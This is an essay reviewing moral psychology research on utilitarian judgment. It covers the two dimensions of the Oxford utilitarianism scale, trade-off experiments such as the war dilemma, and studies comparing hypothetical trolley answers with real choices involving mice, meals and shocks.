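Someone who thought like a utilitarian would agree with both sets of statements, those about impartial concern for others and those about harming some people to help more. In the general public, agreement with one set barely predicts agreement with the other. Only moral philosophers tended to accept both or reject both. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, found the same weak link between the two sets among German speakers with an average age of 25.

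| Group | People | Correlation between the two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Public, first sample | 960 | 0.04 |
| Public, second sample | 282 | 0.14 |
| German speakers | 378 | 0.04 |
| Moral philosophers | 81 | 0.75 |

In the second public sample, 50 people scored high on both dimensions; about 40 would have done so if the two were unrelated. Only 4% of the sample agreed strongly overall (an average of 5 or more across the whole scale), but 16% did so on impartial beneficence.

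The researchers' choice of statements may have made the dimensions look somewhat more separate than they are. They looked for statements that fitted clearly into one group, and removed one statement partly because it touched on both instrumental harm and impartiality. But the two groups had already emerged from the full list, so the choice of statements can't fully explain the separation.

The two dimensions also go with different traits. These correlations come from the second public sample:

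| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Imaginary gift to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Protecting the environment for future people | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| Religiosity | 0.15 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Accepting sacrifices in dilemmas | 0.21 | 0.32 |

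Earlier researchers had linked utilitarian responses to low empathy, which is surprising because utilitarianism aims at everyone's happiness. The results in the table suggest that this link appears because empathy makes people both care about strangers and recoil from killing one, and sacrificial dilemmas measure only the second effect. Enjoyment of hard thinking was not associated with either dimension, so these results don't support the idea that people reach impartial views mainly by reasoning.

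The last row partly contradicts the 2015 studies. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence accepted somewhat more sacrifices (r = 0.21), and this correlation was not reliably smaller than the one for instrumental harm. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the wording may have mattered, because the earlier dilemmas asked what "you" should do and the new ones asked about a third person. Some people who accept sacrifices may be expressing a broader concern for others, though impartial beneficence scores account for only about 4% of the variation in acceptance.

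### The scale in other languages

Ambrasė and colleagues found that a model with one underlying tendency fitted their data very badly. The two-tendency model fitted adequately once they allowed for extra similarity within two pairs of statements, including the pair about the leg and the kidney. Scores on instrumental harm strongly predicted acceptance of sacrifices (*r* = 0.64), while scores on impartial beneficence barely did (*r* = 0.13).

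They also report that Turkish, French and Spanish versions reproduced the two dimensions. In a larger comparison of languages, however, some translations did not, including an earlier German one. In the Turkish study, the correlations with empathy were reversed. The two dimensions are therefore separate in several countries, but empathy may not explain the separation everywhere.

Some researchers have proposed splitting impartial beneficence further, into general beneficence, self-sacrifice and the distinction between acting and omitting. Ambrasė and colleagues object that utilitarianism unites these ideas, so separating them would misrepresent the theory. This is a good reason to keep them together when describing utilitarianism, but not when describing how the public thinks. Utilitarianism also unites impartial beneficence with instrumental harm, and studies of the public measure those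 two separately.

### Strangers, relatives and oneself

Caviola and Greene report that people feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning in front of them than a child in a distant poor country. People favour their own group even when experimenters form the groups by a trivial trait, such as colour preference. Kahane and colleagues report that the median yearly gift to charity in Britain was £168, and that none of the four most popular causes focused on the developing world. Many supporters of effective altruism pledge to give a tenth of their salary, which would have been £2,700 for someone on the median salary. People often give less than they think they should, so these figures are better evidence of behaviour than of moral judgment.

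Partiality also affects sacrificial dilemmas. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) cites studies in which acceptance of a sacrifice depended on whether the people involved were foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives. Zheng and colleagues' undistracted students also favoured the sacrifice much less often in the study where the victims included a relative than in the other study, although the two studies used different students.

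Kahane concludes that these responses lack the impartiality that distinguishes utilitarianism. But they could still involve adding up welfare, with some people's welfare given more weight than others'. For example, someone who counts her brother's life as equal to ten strangers' lives would refuse to sacrifice him to save five strangers but would agree to do it to save twenty.

Kahane and colleagues describe research in which participants thought it less moral to treat everyone alike than to put those close to one first, because they inferred that the impartial person lacked empathy and compassion. On the scale, however, people with more empathic concern scored higher for impartial beneficence. This may be because three of the five impartial beneficence statements are about giving up something of one's own, and only one is about favouring people one is close to.

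The fourth of the 2015 studies suggests that demanding self-sacrifice for the greater good and putting the greater good before family or country have partly different sources. In some of its seven stories, the greater good conflicted with a person's own comfort, as when someone bought a new phone instead of giving the money away. In the others, it conflicted with family or country. People who favoured the greater good in one group of stories tended to do so in the other (*r* = 0.35), but people with more psychopathic traits were less willing to demand self-sacrifice (*r* = −0.15) and more willing to put the greater good before family or country (*r* = 0.19).

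Kahane and colleagues attribute the second result to weaker personal attachments. A man who saves the peace negotiator instead of his mother may care deeply about the people a peace would save, or he may not care much about his mother. Someone who knows only what he did can't tell which, so people have some reason to be suspicious of those who are impartial.

People who accepted more sacrifices were also slightly more willing to put the greater good before family and country (*r* = 0.16). The researchers attributed this correlation to psychopathic traits because it was no longer significant after they controlled for those traits. But it fell only to 0.11, so psychopathic traits may not explain all of it.

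### Concern for outcomes in a single case

Defenders of sacrificial dilemmas reply that a concern with outcomes can drive people's answers in a particular case even if they don't apply one theory throughout their lives. A dispatcher with one ambulance may send it to a crash with five casualties rather than a crash with one because more people are hurt there, and then spend her wages on her own children. Her spending doesn't show that she was indifferent to the number of casualties when she sent the ambulance.

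Everett and Kahane (2020), in *Switching Tracks?*, describe how defenders distinguish five senses in which a judgment can be utilitarian:

1. It agrees with what the theory recommends.
2. It comes from calculating total welfare.
3. It expresses a real concern for the greater good in that situation.
4. It expresses a general concern for the greater good.
5. It comes from deliberately applying the theory.

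The dispatcher's decision is utilitarian in the third sense but not in the fourth or fifth. As Conway argues, dilemmas can still help researchers study the mental processes behind such decisions.

Everett and Kahane accept that some people who endorse a sacrifice are concerned about saving more lives, as process dissociation studies suggest, but argue that this concern isn't distinctively utilitarian, since saving more lives is better according to nearly every moral theory. Kahane thinks the concern reflects an ordinary duty to save lives, which people weigh against the duty not to kill. Utilitarianism would require killing one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one, and he doubts that more than a handful of people would agree to that.

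They also doubt that the same processes operate outside sacrificial dilemmas. The process-dissociation measure of concern for outcomes, *U*, is unrelated or negatively related to the belief that affluent people should do more for the distant poor. In one experiment they cite, prompting people to rely on intuition made them accept fewer sacrifices but didn't change their judgments about self-sacrifice and impartial help. That experiment deserves less weight than the correlations because Rehren's combined analysis found that such methods have very little average effect on sacrificial judgments.

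The defenders' reply succeeds if they claim only that concern for outcomes influences many answers to these dilemmas, since a lack of correlation with charitable views can't refute that. But a researcher who relies on this reply can't also call a person, or a group of patients, "more utilitarian" because they would push the man. Kahane and colleagues compare that inference to calling someone an atheist because he rejects a religious rule against eating pork.

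### Whether there is a single utilitarian core

People who accept more instrumental harm endorse only slightly more impartial beneficence. The relationship would be stronger if people differed mainly in how utilitarian they were. Even the larger of the two public correlations, 0.14, means that one score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. Empathy slightly weakens the correlation because it raises one score and lowers the other. Controlling for empathy, using the figures above, increases the correlation to about 0.21, which is still weak.

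The two kinds of judgment could be independent even if concern for welfare contributes to both. Suppose that everyone gives the same weight, *a*, to other people's welfare, but people differ in how strongly they object to killing, *b*, and in how much priority they give themselves, *s*. Their approval of killing one to save five is then 4*a* − *b*, and the strength of their belief that they must give money away is *aG* − *s*, where *G* is the good the money would do. If *b* and *s* are unrelated, the two judgments will be unrelated too.

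So someone who thinks moral psychology is fundamentally utilitarian could say that everyone has the same utilitarian core, and that an aversion to killing and a preference for oneself distort it separately. The near-zero correlations are consistent with this view but don't support it, because they would look the same if *a* stood for two separate concerns, one for rescuing people in emergencies and one for helping the poor. The view also fits badly with process dissociation. People differ in *U*, and if *U* measured a general concern for welfare, people with a higher *U* should also think they owe more to distant strangers.

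The philosophers' responses show that the two dimensions can go together. Part of the high correlation probably comes from recruitment, because the researchers deliberately approached both utilitarian and anti-utilitarian institutions, and a sample with many people at the extremes produces a higher correlation. Philosophical training may also have taught the respondents to see the two dimensions as parts of one theory. But the correlation was about as high among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78), so if training is responsible, most of its effect must come early. Alternatively, moral philosophy may attract people who already accept or reject both.

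Kahane and colleagues suggest that people become utilitarians by two routes. Some begin with a strong concern for everyone and come to accept harming a few people as a consequence. Others begin by rejecting traditional prohibitions and adopt impartial concern as a principle to replace them. The researchers predict that the second group gives less money to charity.

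## Experiments that let people balance lives by degree

Kahane suggests that people who would push the man off the footbridge weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to kill. Standard dilemmas can't show whether he is right, because they offer only two answers. One person may refuse to push because she thinks nothing could justify killing, and another because he thinks it would take at least ten lives to justify it. Both would refuse with five people on the track, but the second person would push if there were 50. Even then, he may not have weighed the two duties. He might feel two absolute demands, to save the 50 and not to kill, and obey whichever feels stronger at the time. Someone who weighs the duties should sometimes choose a middle course if there is one.

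In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) wrote a dilemma that lets people make compromise judgments, which partly satisfy two conflicting moral values instead of fully satisfying one.

### The war dilemma

In one dilemma, country A is certain to win a war that the rulers of country B started against the wishes of their own civilians. A can fight B's army, bomb B's civilians, or do some of both. The more civilians it kills, the sooner B will surrender and the fewer soldiers will die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A does no bombing. Killing 4 million civilians would save almost all of them, and a smaller campaign would save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants chose the combination of deaths that they felt was morally right. The utilitarian response is to kill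 all 4 million civilians, because that leaves the fewest people dead. The usual deontological response is to kill none.

The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online and gave each of them 21 scenarios. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 million to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen of the scenarios included intermediate options. Everyone judged all 21 scenarios under two framings. In one, the civilians opposed the war and the army had conscripted the soldiers. In the other, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

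71% of participants made compromise judgments in at least one of their two framings. Few of these judgments were mistakes, because in each framing 85% of the people who compromised did so at least three times. People also chose to save a larger share of the soldiers when the bombing would save more of them per civilian killed.

Guzmán and colleagues attribute the results to a "moral trade-off system" produced by natural selection. In their example, a forager has a sick brother and a neighbour with ten fish left. He may feel it would be right to steal three, which would help his brother without harming his neighbour too much. On their account, the mind gives each value a weight, works out the available options, and picks the one that scores highest, while people are aware only of the result, which feels like an intuition. The experiment tests whether people make such trade-offs, but not whether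 the ability evolved for that purpose.

### A test of consistency

People might choose middle options because they are confused or dislike extremes. To find out whether participants had stable priorities, the researchers used a test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Someone violates it if her choices imply both that one outcome is better than another and that it isn't. Here is a violation that a participant could have committed in two of the scenarios:

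| Scenario | Options (millions of civilians spared and soldiers saved) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 0, 1 and 3, or 0 and 7 | 1 and 3 |
| Second | 3 and 0, 2 and 2, 1 and 4, or 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |

In the first scenario, she chooses 1 and 3 over 0 and 7. Since 0 and 7 is plainly better than 0 and 6, she must think 1 and 3 is better than 0 and 6. In the second, she chooses 0 and 6 over 1 and 4. Since 1 and 4 is plainly better than 1 and 3, she must think 0 and 6 is better than 1 and 3, which contradicts what her first choice implied. She gave up 4 million soldiers to spare a million civilians, but wouldn't give up 2 million soldiers to do the same.

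Contradictions can also arise through a chain of several choices, so a participant could commit up to 152 violations in the 21 scenarios. Someone answering at random would typically commit 61. Yet between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the framing, committed none. Some of them spared every civilian each time, which made contradiction impossible. But among those who compromised, 58% to 64% committed no violations, and about 90% committed seven or fewer.

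The researchers also simulated people who responded to the number of soldiers saved as the sample did on average, but whose answer to each scenario was unrelated to their other answers. These simulated people typically committed 45 violations, so responding to the number saved is not enough to make choices consistent.

Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, and that conscious reasoning couldn't either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between options. But always sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers is a simple rule that produces consistent compromises, at least before the options are rounded to whole millions. Someone who follows it always chooses the option with the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, so her choices never conflict. She doesn't need to remember her earlier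 answers or consider how much anyone's life matters. This rule can't explain the results as a whole, because someone following it would save the same share of soldiers no matter how many each civilian death saved. But it shows that consistency alone doesn't prove that a person is weighing values, or that she is doing so unconsciously.

People may also be consistent only while the form of the question stays the same. In six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that the ranking of two actions could reverse when the judgment was asked for in a different way. Guzmán and colleagues could accept this, since they think the mind sets new weights for each situation. But if rewording the question can alter the weights, the consistency they found doesn't show that people have lasting moral priorities.

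### How much the civilians counted

To estimate the weights, Guzmán and colleagues averaged everyone's answers and fitted a formula to the averages. In the formula, *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, and *v* is how right the outcome seems:

v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

The weight on civilians is α, and a value of 0.5 means that both groups count equally. The other parameter, σ, measures how strongly people respond to changes in how many soldiers each civilian death saves. When neither group had wanted the war, α was 0.61 and σ was about 2, so the formula becomes *v* = √(0.61*c*) + √(0.39*s*). Because of the square roots, each additional million saved in a group adds less to *v* than the million before.

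Suppose that 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves two of them, so killing 3 million civilians would save them all. If *c* million civilians are spared, the number of soldiers saved, in millions, is *s* = 6 − 2*c*. The formula gives the highest score when *s*/*c* = 2^σ × (1 − α)/α, which is 4 × 0.39/0.61, or about 2.56. Combining the two equations gives *c* = 6/4.56, so the highest-scoring outcome spares about 1.3 million civilians and saves about 3.4 million soldiers.

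| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Score (*v*) | Total saved (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.03 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.04 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.35 | 3 |

A utilitarian who values every life equally would choose the first row. The formula can represent her preferences by letting σ grow towards infinity. Then 1/σ approaches zero and (σ − 1)/σ approaches one, so *v* approaches *c* + *s*, the total number of people saved. In this example the total is 6 − *c*, so she would maximize it by sparing no civilians. The average participant's choice saves 1.3 million fewer people than hers.

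The average participant would not be a utilitarian even if they gave both groups equal weight. With α at 0.5 and σ still at 2, the best outcome would spare a million civilians, and 2 million soldiers would die as a result. Even when each civilian death saved seven soldiers, the best outcome under the formula with α at 0.61 would spare about 18% of the civilians.

The weights also depended on who had wanted the war. The last two columns apply each set of estimates to the same example:

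| Framing | α | σ | Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.98 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.99 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

People apparently thought that those who chose the war should bear more of its harm. A utilitarian would care who chose the war only if that changed how much welfare each death destroyed.

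The formula describes the sample as a whole but may not describe any single person in it, because a mixture of people who spared every civilian and people who spared none would also average out to a compromise. The evidence that individuals balance the two values comes from the intermediate choices they made.

### Greene's reply

Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene had earlier suggested that some dilemmas feel impossible to resolve because the mind treats the ban on harming people as absolute and can't trade it against other values. They called for experiments to test this. Guzmán and colleagues took the suggestion to be part of Greene's dual-process theory and concluded that the theory leaves no room for compromise judgments.

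Greene objected in a letter published in 2023 that his theory leaves room for such judgments, because it allows people to respond to the number of lives at stake. He cited his research on how the brain combines emotional aversion with an assessment of the benefits. He also wrote, in a passage that Cohen and Quinlan quote in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, that personal force is thought to trigger the "non-negotiable" response. A participant who decides how many civilians a foreign air force should bomb isn't using personal force.

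In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues argue that Greene had not addressed their main result, that people's compromises were consistent with one another. They say that his research on combining emotion and benefit concerned how acceptable people found extreme options. In their view, it gives no way to predict how many civilians someone would choose to spare and includes no process for finding the best of several options.

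They are right that Greene's theory didn't predict these results, but a small change would make it fit them. Suppose emotion produces an aversion that grows with each civilian killed, reasoning produces an estimate of the benefit, and people choose the option with the best balance of the two. Two separate processes would then still lead to consistent compromises. Greene would have to give up the idea of an absolute demand in cases like this one, but he could keep it for cases like the footbridge.

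The war dilemma can't refute the narrower claim about personal force. Guzmán and colleagues expected bombing to provoke a strong prohibition because bombing civilians in the Second World War caused such outrage, but outrage at a policy may differ from the horror of pushing someone to his death. A better test would involve personal force and also offer a middle course. For example, each man pushed off the bridge might slow the trolley enough for two more people on the track to escape. If the prohibition is absolute, people would push either everyone or no one.

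### The ratio of lives saved to lives lost

In the war dilemma, the share of soldiers that people chose to save depended on how many soldiers each civilian death would save, and hardly at all on whether 2 million or 7 million were at risk. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, found a similar pattern with yes-or-no choices. In their first study, 110 people each read about a plan that would save people from a terrorist attack but required a bystander's death. They rated whether the agent should carry it out, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

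| Plan | Average rating | In favour of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| Take a 2% risk of killing 1 to save 2 | 2.04 | 82% |

The first two plans each save a net one life, but people rated them very differently. The researchers then raised the numbers while keeping the ratio at two saved for every one killed. About half of participants favoured killing 1 person to save 2, about half favoured killing 10 to save 20, and 59% favoured killing 100 to save 200. These differences were not statistically significant, although with 135 participants the study could have missed a small effect.

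Ryazanov and colleagues argue that the results fit threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, but becomes permissible when enough is at stake. Philosophers usually illustrate this view with catastrophes, such as the destruction of a city, but many people in these experiments seem to have had much lower thresholds. If the groups were otherwise alike, the rise from 27% to 80% means that at least half of the participants would have said no to the first plan and yes to the third, so they neither forbid all killing nor accept it whenever it does more good than harm.

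Someone with a threshold of this kind, who would kill only if the plan saves more than *t* people for each one killed, is also weighing lives, because she counts each killing as equal to *t* deaths that she fails to prevent. For a utilitarian, *t* is one. But a fixed threshold can't explain the compromises in the war dilemma. Within each scenario, every civilian death saves about the same number of soldiers, so someone with a fixed threshold who is willing to kill the first civilian has no reason to stop before the last.

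As in the footbridge case, a utilitarian who doubted that the plan would work could show the same pattern. She would need to be more than 99% sure of success to kill 99 people to save 100, but only a little over 50% sure to kill one to save two. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), by several of the same researchers, had reported that people replace the outcomes stated in a story with their own estimates, even when the story says an action is certain to succeed. Doubt is therefore a serious rival explanation for the first row of the table. It explains the second row less well, since about half the participants would have had to think the plan had no better than an even chance of working.

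Approval was much higher in a more detailed story, in which Bob can destroy a stray missile before it hits a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. When destroying the missile would kill one person and save two, 80% favoured doing it. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that concrete details make people more willing to act. But the bystander's death is also necessary for the plan against the terrorists, while the deaths in the field are a side effect, which people generally find easier to accept.

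The researchers used the missile story to test how people respond to risk. One group of 616 participants considered explosions that might or might not kill anyone, while another group of 603 considered explosions that would certainly kill, but the missile might miss the house anyway. The researchers kept the expected number of deaths the same by adjusting the number of people. For example, some participants judged a 1% risk of killing 100 people, and others judged the certain death of one.

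| Probability | Average rating when the killing was uncertain | Average rating when the rescue was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.62 |

People judged much as a utilitarian would when the killing was uncertain, treating a small risk to many like certain death for a few, but not when the rescue was uncertain. To prevent the certain deaths of five people, 72% would kill four, but only 27% would kill four to remove a 1% risk of death for 500. A utilitarian who trusts the figures would see no difference between these choices, because both prevent five expected deaths. This can't be because people treat 1% as zero, since they would then have been much more willing to impose a 1% risk of death than a certain one.

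Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. If so, people may not feel free to ignore a small risk of killing, but may feel they have some choice about whom to rescue, and so prefer a rescue that is sure to help. People also tend to prefer sure gains to gambles when they choose for themselves, so the preference for a sure rescue may not have a specifically moral source.

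### What people value when they compare groups

Cohen and Ahn proposed in 2016 that a single process produces all answers to sacrificial dilemmas. According to their "subjective utilitarian theory", people choose the option with the greatest value to them. Its successor, psychological value theory, includes a way to measure that value before participants see a dilemma. Researchers tell participants that a chimpanzee is worth 1,000 points and ask them to rate other things by comparison, so something half as valuable gets 500. Participants have rated nuns, terrorists, toasters and groups of people this way.

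The ratings vary, so the theory represents the value of each item as a range. When someone compares two options, her mind repeatedly draws a value from each range and keeps a running tally of which is higher. She decides when the tally reaches a set limit for one option. If the ranges overlap a lot, she will be slow and will often choose the option that most people value less. The tally can also start closer to one option's limit, which makes that choice faster and more common.

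Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023), in *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, used ratings from American students to predict the answers of British and Chinese students. Participants decided whether to save one person or group by causing the death of another. The choice might involve a nun and a soldier, for example. The model accounted for about 90% of the variation in the averaged choices and response times in both countries. To fit the Chinese students' answers this well, its tally had to start 57% of the way from the middle to the limit for doing nothing, which favored that choice from the outset.

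*Psychological value theory* (Cohen, Cromley and Freda, 2021) found that the value people put on a group's lives depended heavily on who was in the group but barely on how many there were. A utilitarian would value 50 soldiers about 50 times as much as one. In two of the 2023 experiments, the groups contained one person, three to nine people, or 47 to 53. The difference in group size accounted for 34% of the variation in British choices and 31% in Chinese choices, compared with 87% for psychological value in both countries.

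These experiments probably understate the importance of numbers. The groups included paedophiles, terrorists, orphans and nuns, so participants had much besides number to consider. In the trolley cases, where everyone is an anonymous stranger, they have little else to go on. The researchers also measured group size by the difference between the two numbers, although Ryazanov's participants responded mainly to the ratio. The difference between 53 people and 47 is the same as between nine and three, but the ratio is much smaller. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people multiply the value of a life by the number of lives.

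Cohen and Quinlan describe the decision process as consequentialist, because people compare what they would save under each option. They explain the footbridge case by a bias towards doing nothing, which they represent as a head start for that answer. But a head start could also represent a prohibition on killing that enough value can outweigh, and calling it a bias doesn't explain why it is larger when the act is pushing someone. They also define value as the importance, worth or usefulness of something to the observer, not as welfare, so a person who puts her own child before ten strangers is still maximising value.

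### Benefits that soften blame

Outside life-and-death cases, people might weigh benefits against harms when they judge ordinary wrongdoing. A utilitarian counts everybody's welfare, including the wrongdoer's, so an act should seem less wrong if the wrongdoer gained a lot from it. Rosenzweig and Helzer, in *New Evidence for Utilitarianism in Everyday Moral Judgment*, tested this with 29 misdeeds that people had reported in an earlier study of daily life, such as running a red light or blaming a co-worker for one's own mistake. They asked 81 Americans to rate each act on five-point scales for how wrong it was, how much it benefited the wrongdoer, how much it harmed others and how common it was.

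Acts that seemed more beneficial to the wrongdoer seemed less wrong. When the researchers controlled for harm and commonness, each extra point of benefit was associated with a 0.09-point decrease in wrongness. Each extra point of harm was associated with an increase of about 0.48 points. Rosenzweig and Helzer warn against comparing the two figures, because people may use the benefit and harm scales differently.

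In two further studies, researchers tried to change how much benefit people saw in the acts without changing the acts themselves. In one, they told some of the 220 participants to count only material gains, which lowered the ratings of benefit. In the other, they had some of the 202 participants consider five kinds of benefit, which raised the ratings. In both studies, people who saw more benefit in the acts thought them less wrong, and the researchers concluded that changing the perceived benefit had changed the moral judgments.

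That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but not how much benefit each person saw, and they don't report whether the two groups differed in their overall ratings of wrongness. People's moral judgments could also have shaped how much benefit they saw. Someone who disapproves of stripping for money, for example, may insist for that reason that it does the stripper no good.

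If benefits do soften blame, the reason may be that they change how people see the wrongdoer's motive, not that people add them to a total. A wrong that brings the wrongdoer nothing can look like pure malice. Participants gave throwing rocks at a dog one of the lowest ratings for benefit and one of the highest for wrongness. A person who steals because he needs the money has an understandable motive, and someone who believes in rights can consider that when deciding how harshly to judge him. Researchers could test the utilitarian explanation by describing a thief who unexpectedly gains far more than he intended. His motive would be the same, so only someone who counts the benefit itself should think the theft less wrong.

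### Why weighing is not yet utilitarianism

A person can weigh lives carefully and consistently without trying to save as many as possible. Guzmán and colleagues make this point, and say "rightness function" instead of the economists' "utility function" so that nobody confuses the two. Someone who cares only about sparing civilians would pass their consistency test, and so would someone who counts a volunteer's life as worth a quarter of a conscript's.

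In the war dilemma, a strict utilitarian who accepts the stated figures has to kill all the civilians in every scenario, because that always leaves the fewest dead. Only 367 of the 1,745 participants (21%) gave the same extreme answer throughout both framings, and some of those always spared the civilians. The count may leave out a few utilitarians who answered carelessly, but most participants clearly weren't following this rule.

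Defenders of the utilitarian interpretation could say that people were allowing for effects the story left out. Bombing civilians might, for example, make other countries readier to do the same in later wars. Suppose this adds harm equal to *k* further deaths for each civilian killed. A utilitarian should then kill all the civilians if each death saves more than 1 + *k* soldiers, and none if it saves fewer. She should stop partway only if the added harm from each additional death rises as more civilians are killed. That is possible, but the first bombs seem likely to do most of the damage to a rule against bombing civilians, in which case the added harm per death would fall.

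## Choices with real consequences

The choice to bomb a city in Guzmán's war dilemma was hypothetical. To find out what people would actually do, researchers have to offer choices that affect somebody, so in practice they use pain or money instead of death.

Such experiments measure behaviour, and people can act against their own moral judgment, for example by hurting a stranger for money even though they think it wrong. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, compared real and imaginary choices about harming someone for profit and found people more willing to do it when the choice was real. This shows that temptation changed how people acted, not what they thought was right. In trolley-like choices the person deciding usually gains nothing, so greed can't make her act against her judgment, although panic or a reluctance to get involved might.

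### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students at Ghent University into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter said that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Other students from the same pool read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

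All the students had also rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten ordinary dilemmas. The last row of the table shows how much each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the button.

| | Real choice | Imagined choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Left the five mice to be shocked | 16% | 34% |
| Change in odds per extra point | × 1.35 (not significant) | × 2.14 |

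So students were less than half as likely to let the five mice be harmed when the mice were real. Their trolley answers did not reliably predict what they did, and neither did their psychopathic traits, empathy or enjoyment of hard thinking. The trolley answers did predict how the real choice felt. For each extra point on their trolley score, students reported 0.7 points less discomfort and 0.6 points less doubt on seven-point scales, and those who pressed the button did so 1.4 seconds sooner.

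Bostyn and colleagues conclude that the students who pressed the button were genuinely concerned for the greater good. That is plausible, but the students might equally have thought that all six mice had the same claim to protection, or that people may redirect a threat but not create one. The study is better evidence against a simple version of Greene's theory. On that version, more emotion should lead to more refusals, and live mice should arouse more emotion than a paragraph about them. A defender could answer that seeing five mice about to suffer is also upsetting, and that this emotion favours pressing the button.

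### Criticisms of the mouse study

*Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) replies to commentaries by four groups of critics. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in another don't show that the two links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this, but reply that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

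Timing also complicates the comparison. Students who imagined the mice did so after finishing the ten dilemmas, while those who faced real mice came to the laboratory one to two weeks later. A person's answers tend to be more consistent when given in one sitting, so the delay might account for some of the gap.

Plunkett and Greene proposed subtracting each student's rating of the deontological option from her rating of the utilitarian one. This score narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of the real choice, but reached it on a more lenient one-sided test. Bostyn and Roets object that subtraction treats someone who finds both options appropriate the same as someone who finds neither appropriate, and that their own analysis had already included both ratings. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley cases were never meant to sort people into types. Researchers use them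 to learn why the same person reacts differently to the switch and footbridge cases, and they can serve that purpose even if they do not predict anyone's behaviour.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubted that the students believed the shocks were real, since many people have heard of Stanley Milgram's experiments, which used fake shocks. Afterwards, the students said they had been 55% sure on average that no shock would come. But only 12 were completely sure, and excluding them did not change the results. Someone who is 55% sure still has a reason to press the button, because pressing it lowers the number of mice she expects to suffer.

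Their other criticism, which matters more for moral judgment, is that the experimenters never asked anyone whether pressing the button was right. A student may have pressed it despite thinking it wrong, or may have thought she ought to press it but frozen.

### Taking meals from children

Colman and colleagues had already run experiments with meals set aside for children at an orphanage in Uganda. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five. In the real version, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked it. In the imaginary version, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would.

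People made fewer sacrifices in reality than in imagination, the opposite of the result with mice. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the harms differ in kind. The children would not have had the extra meals without the experiment, so participants were reducing a gift that children on another continent would receive weeks later. Together, the two results do not support a general rule that real stakes make people either more or less utilitarian.

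In a 2015 experiment, Gold, Pulford and Colman measured both judgments and actions. Some participants could save five meals by clicking a switch, while others had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge case. Significantly more people judged the action permissible with the switch than with the photograph, but the share who took it did not differ significantly. People's judgments of what was right were still related to what they did.

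These results do not establish that people are utilitarians in practice and object to the footbridge only in theory. Colman and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that the acts were equally common. Dragging a photograph also requires none of the muscular force that seems to lower approval of pushing. Even a real gap between judging and acting would not show that the act reveals someone's true morality, because people can act against their own moral judgment. Those who thought moving the photograph was permissible could move it or leave it without doing so, but anyone who moved it while thinking it forbidden would have acted against their judgment.

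### Shocks to people

Bostyn and a larger team later replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants answered imaginary dilemmas, and two weeks later met three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to have the third person shocked instead, by walking up to that person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder.

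This time the imaginary dilemmas did predict behaviour. The summary of *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* calls the link moderate, while Bostyn's own article calls it "only very modest". Along with the mouse study, this suggests that trolley answers only weakly predict what a person will do.

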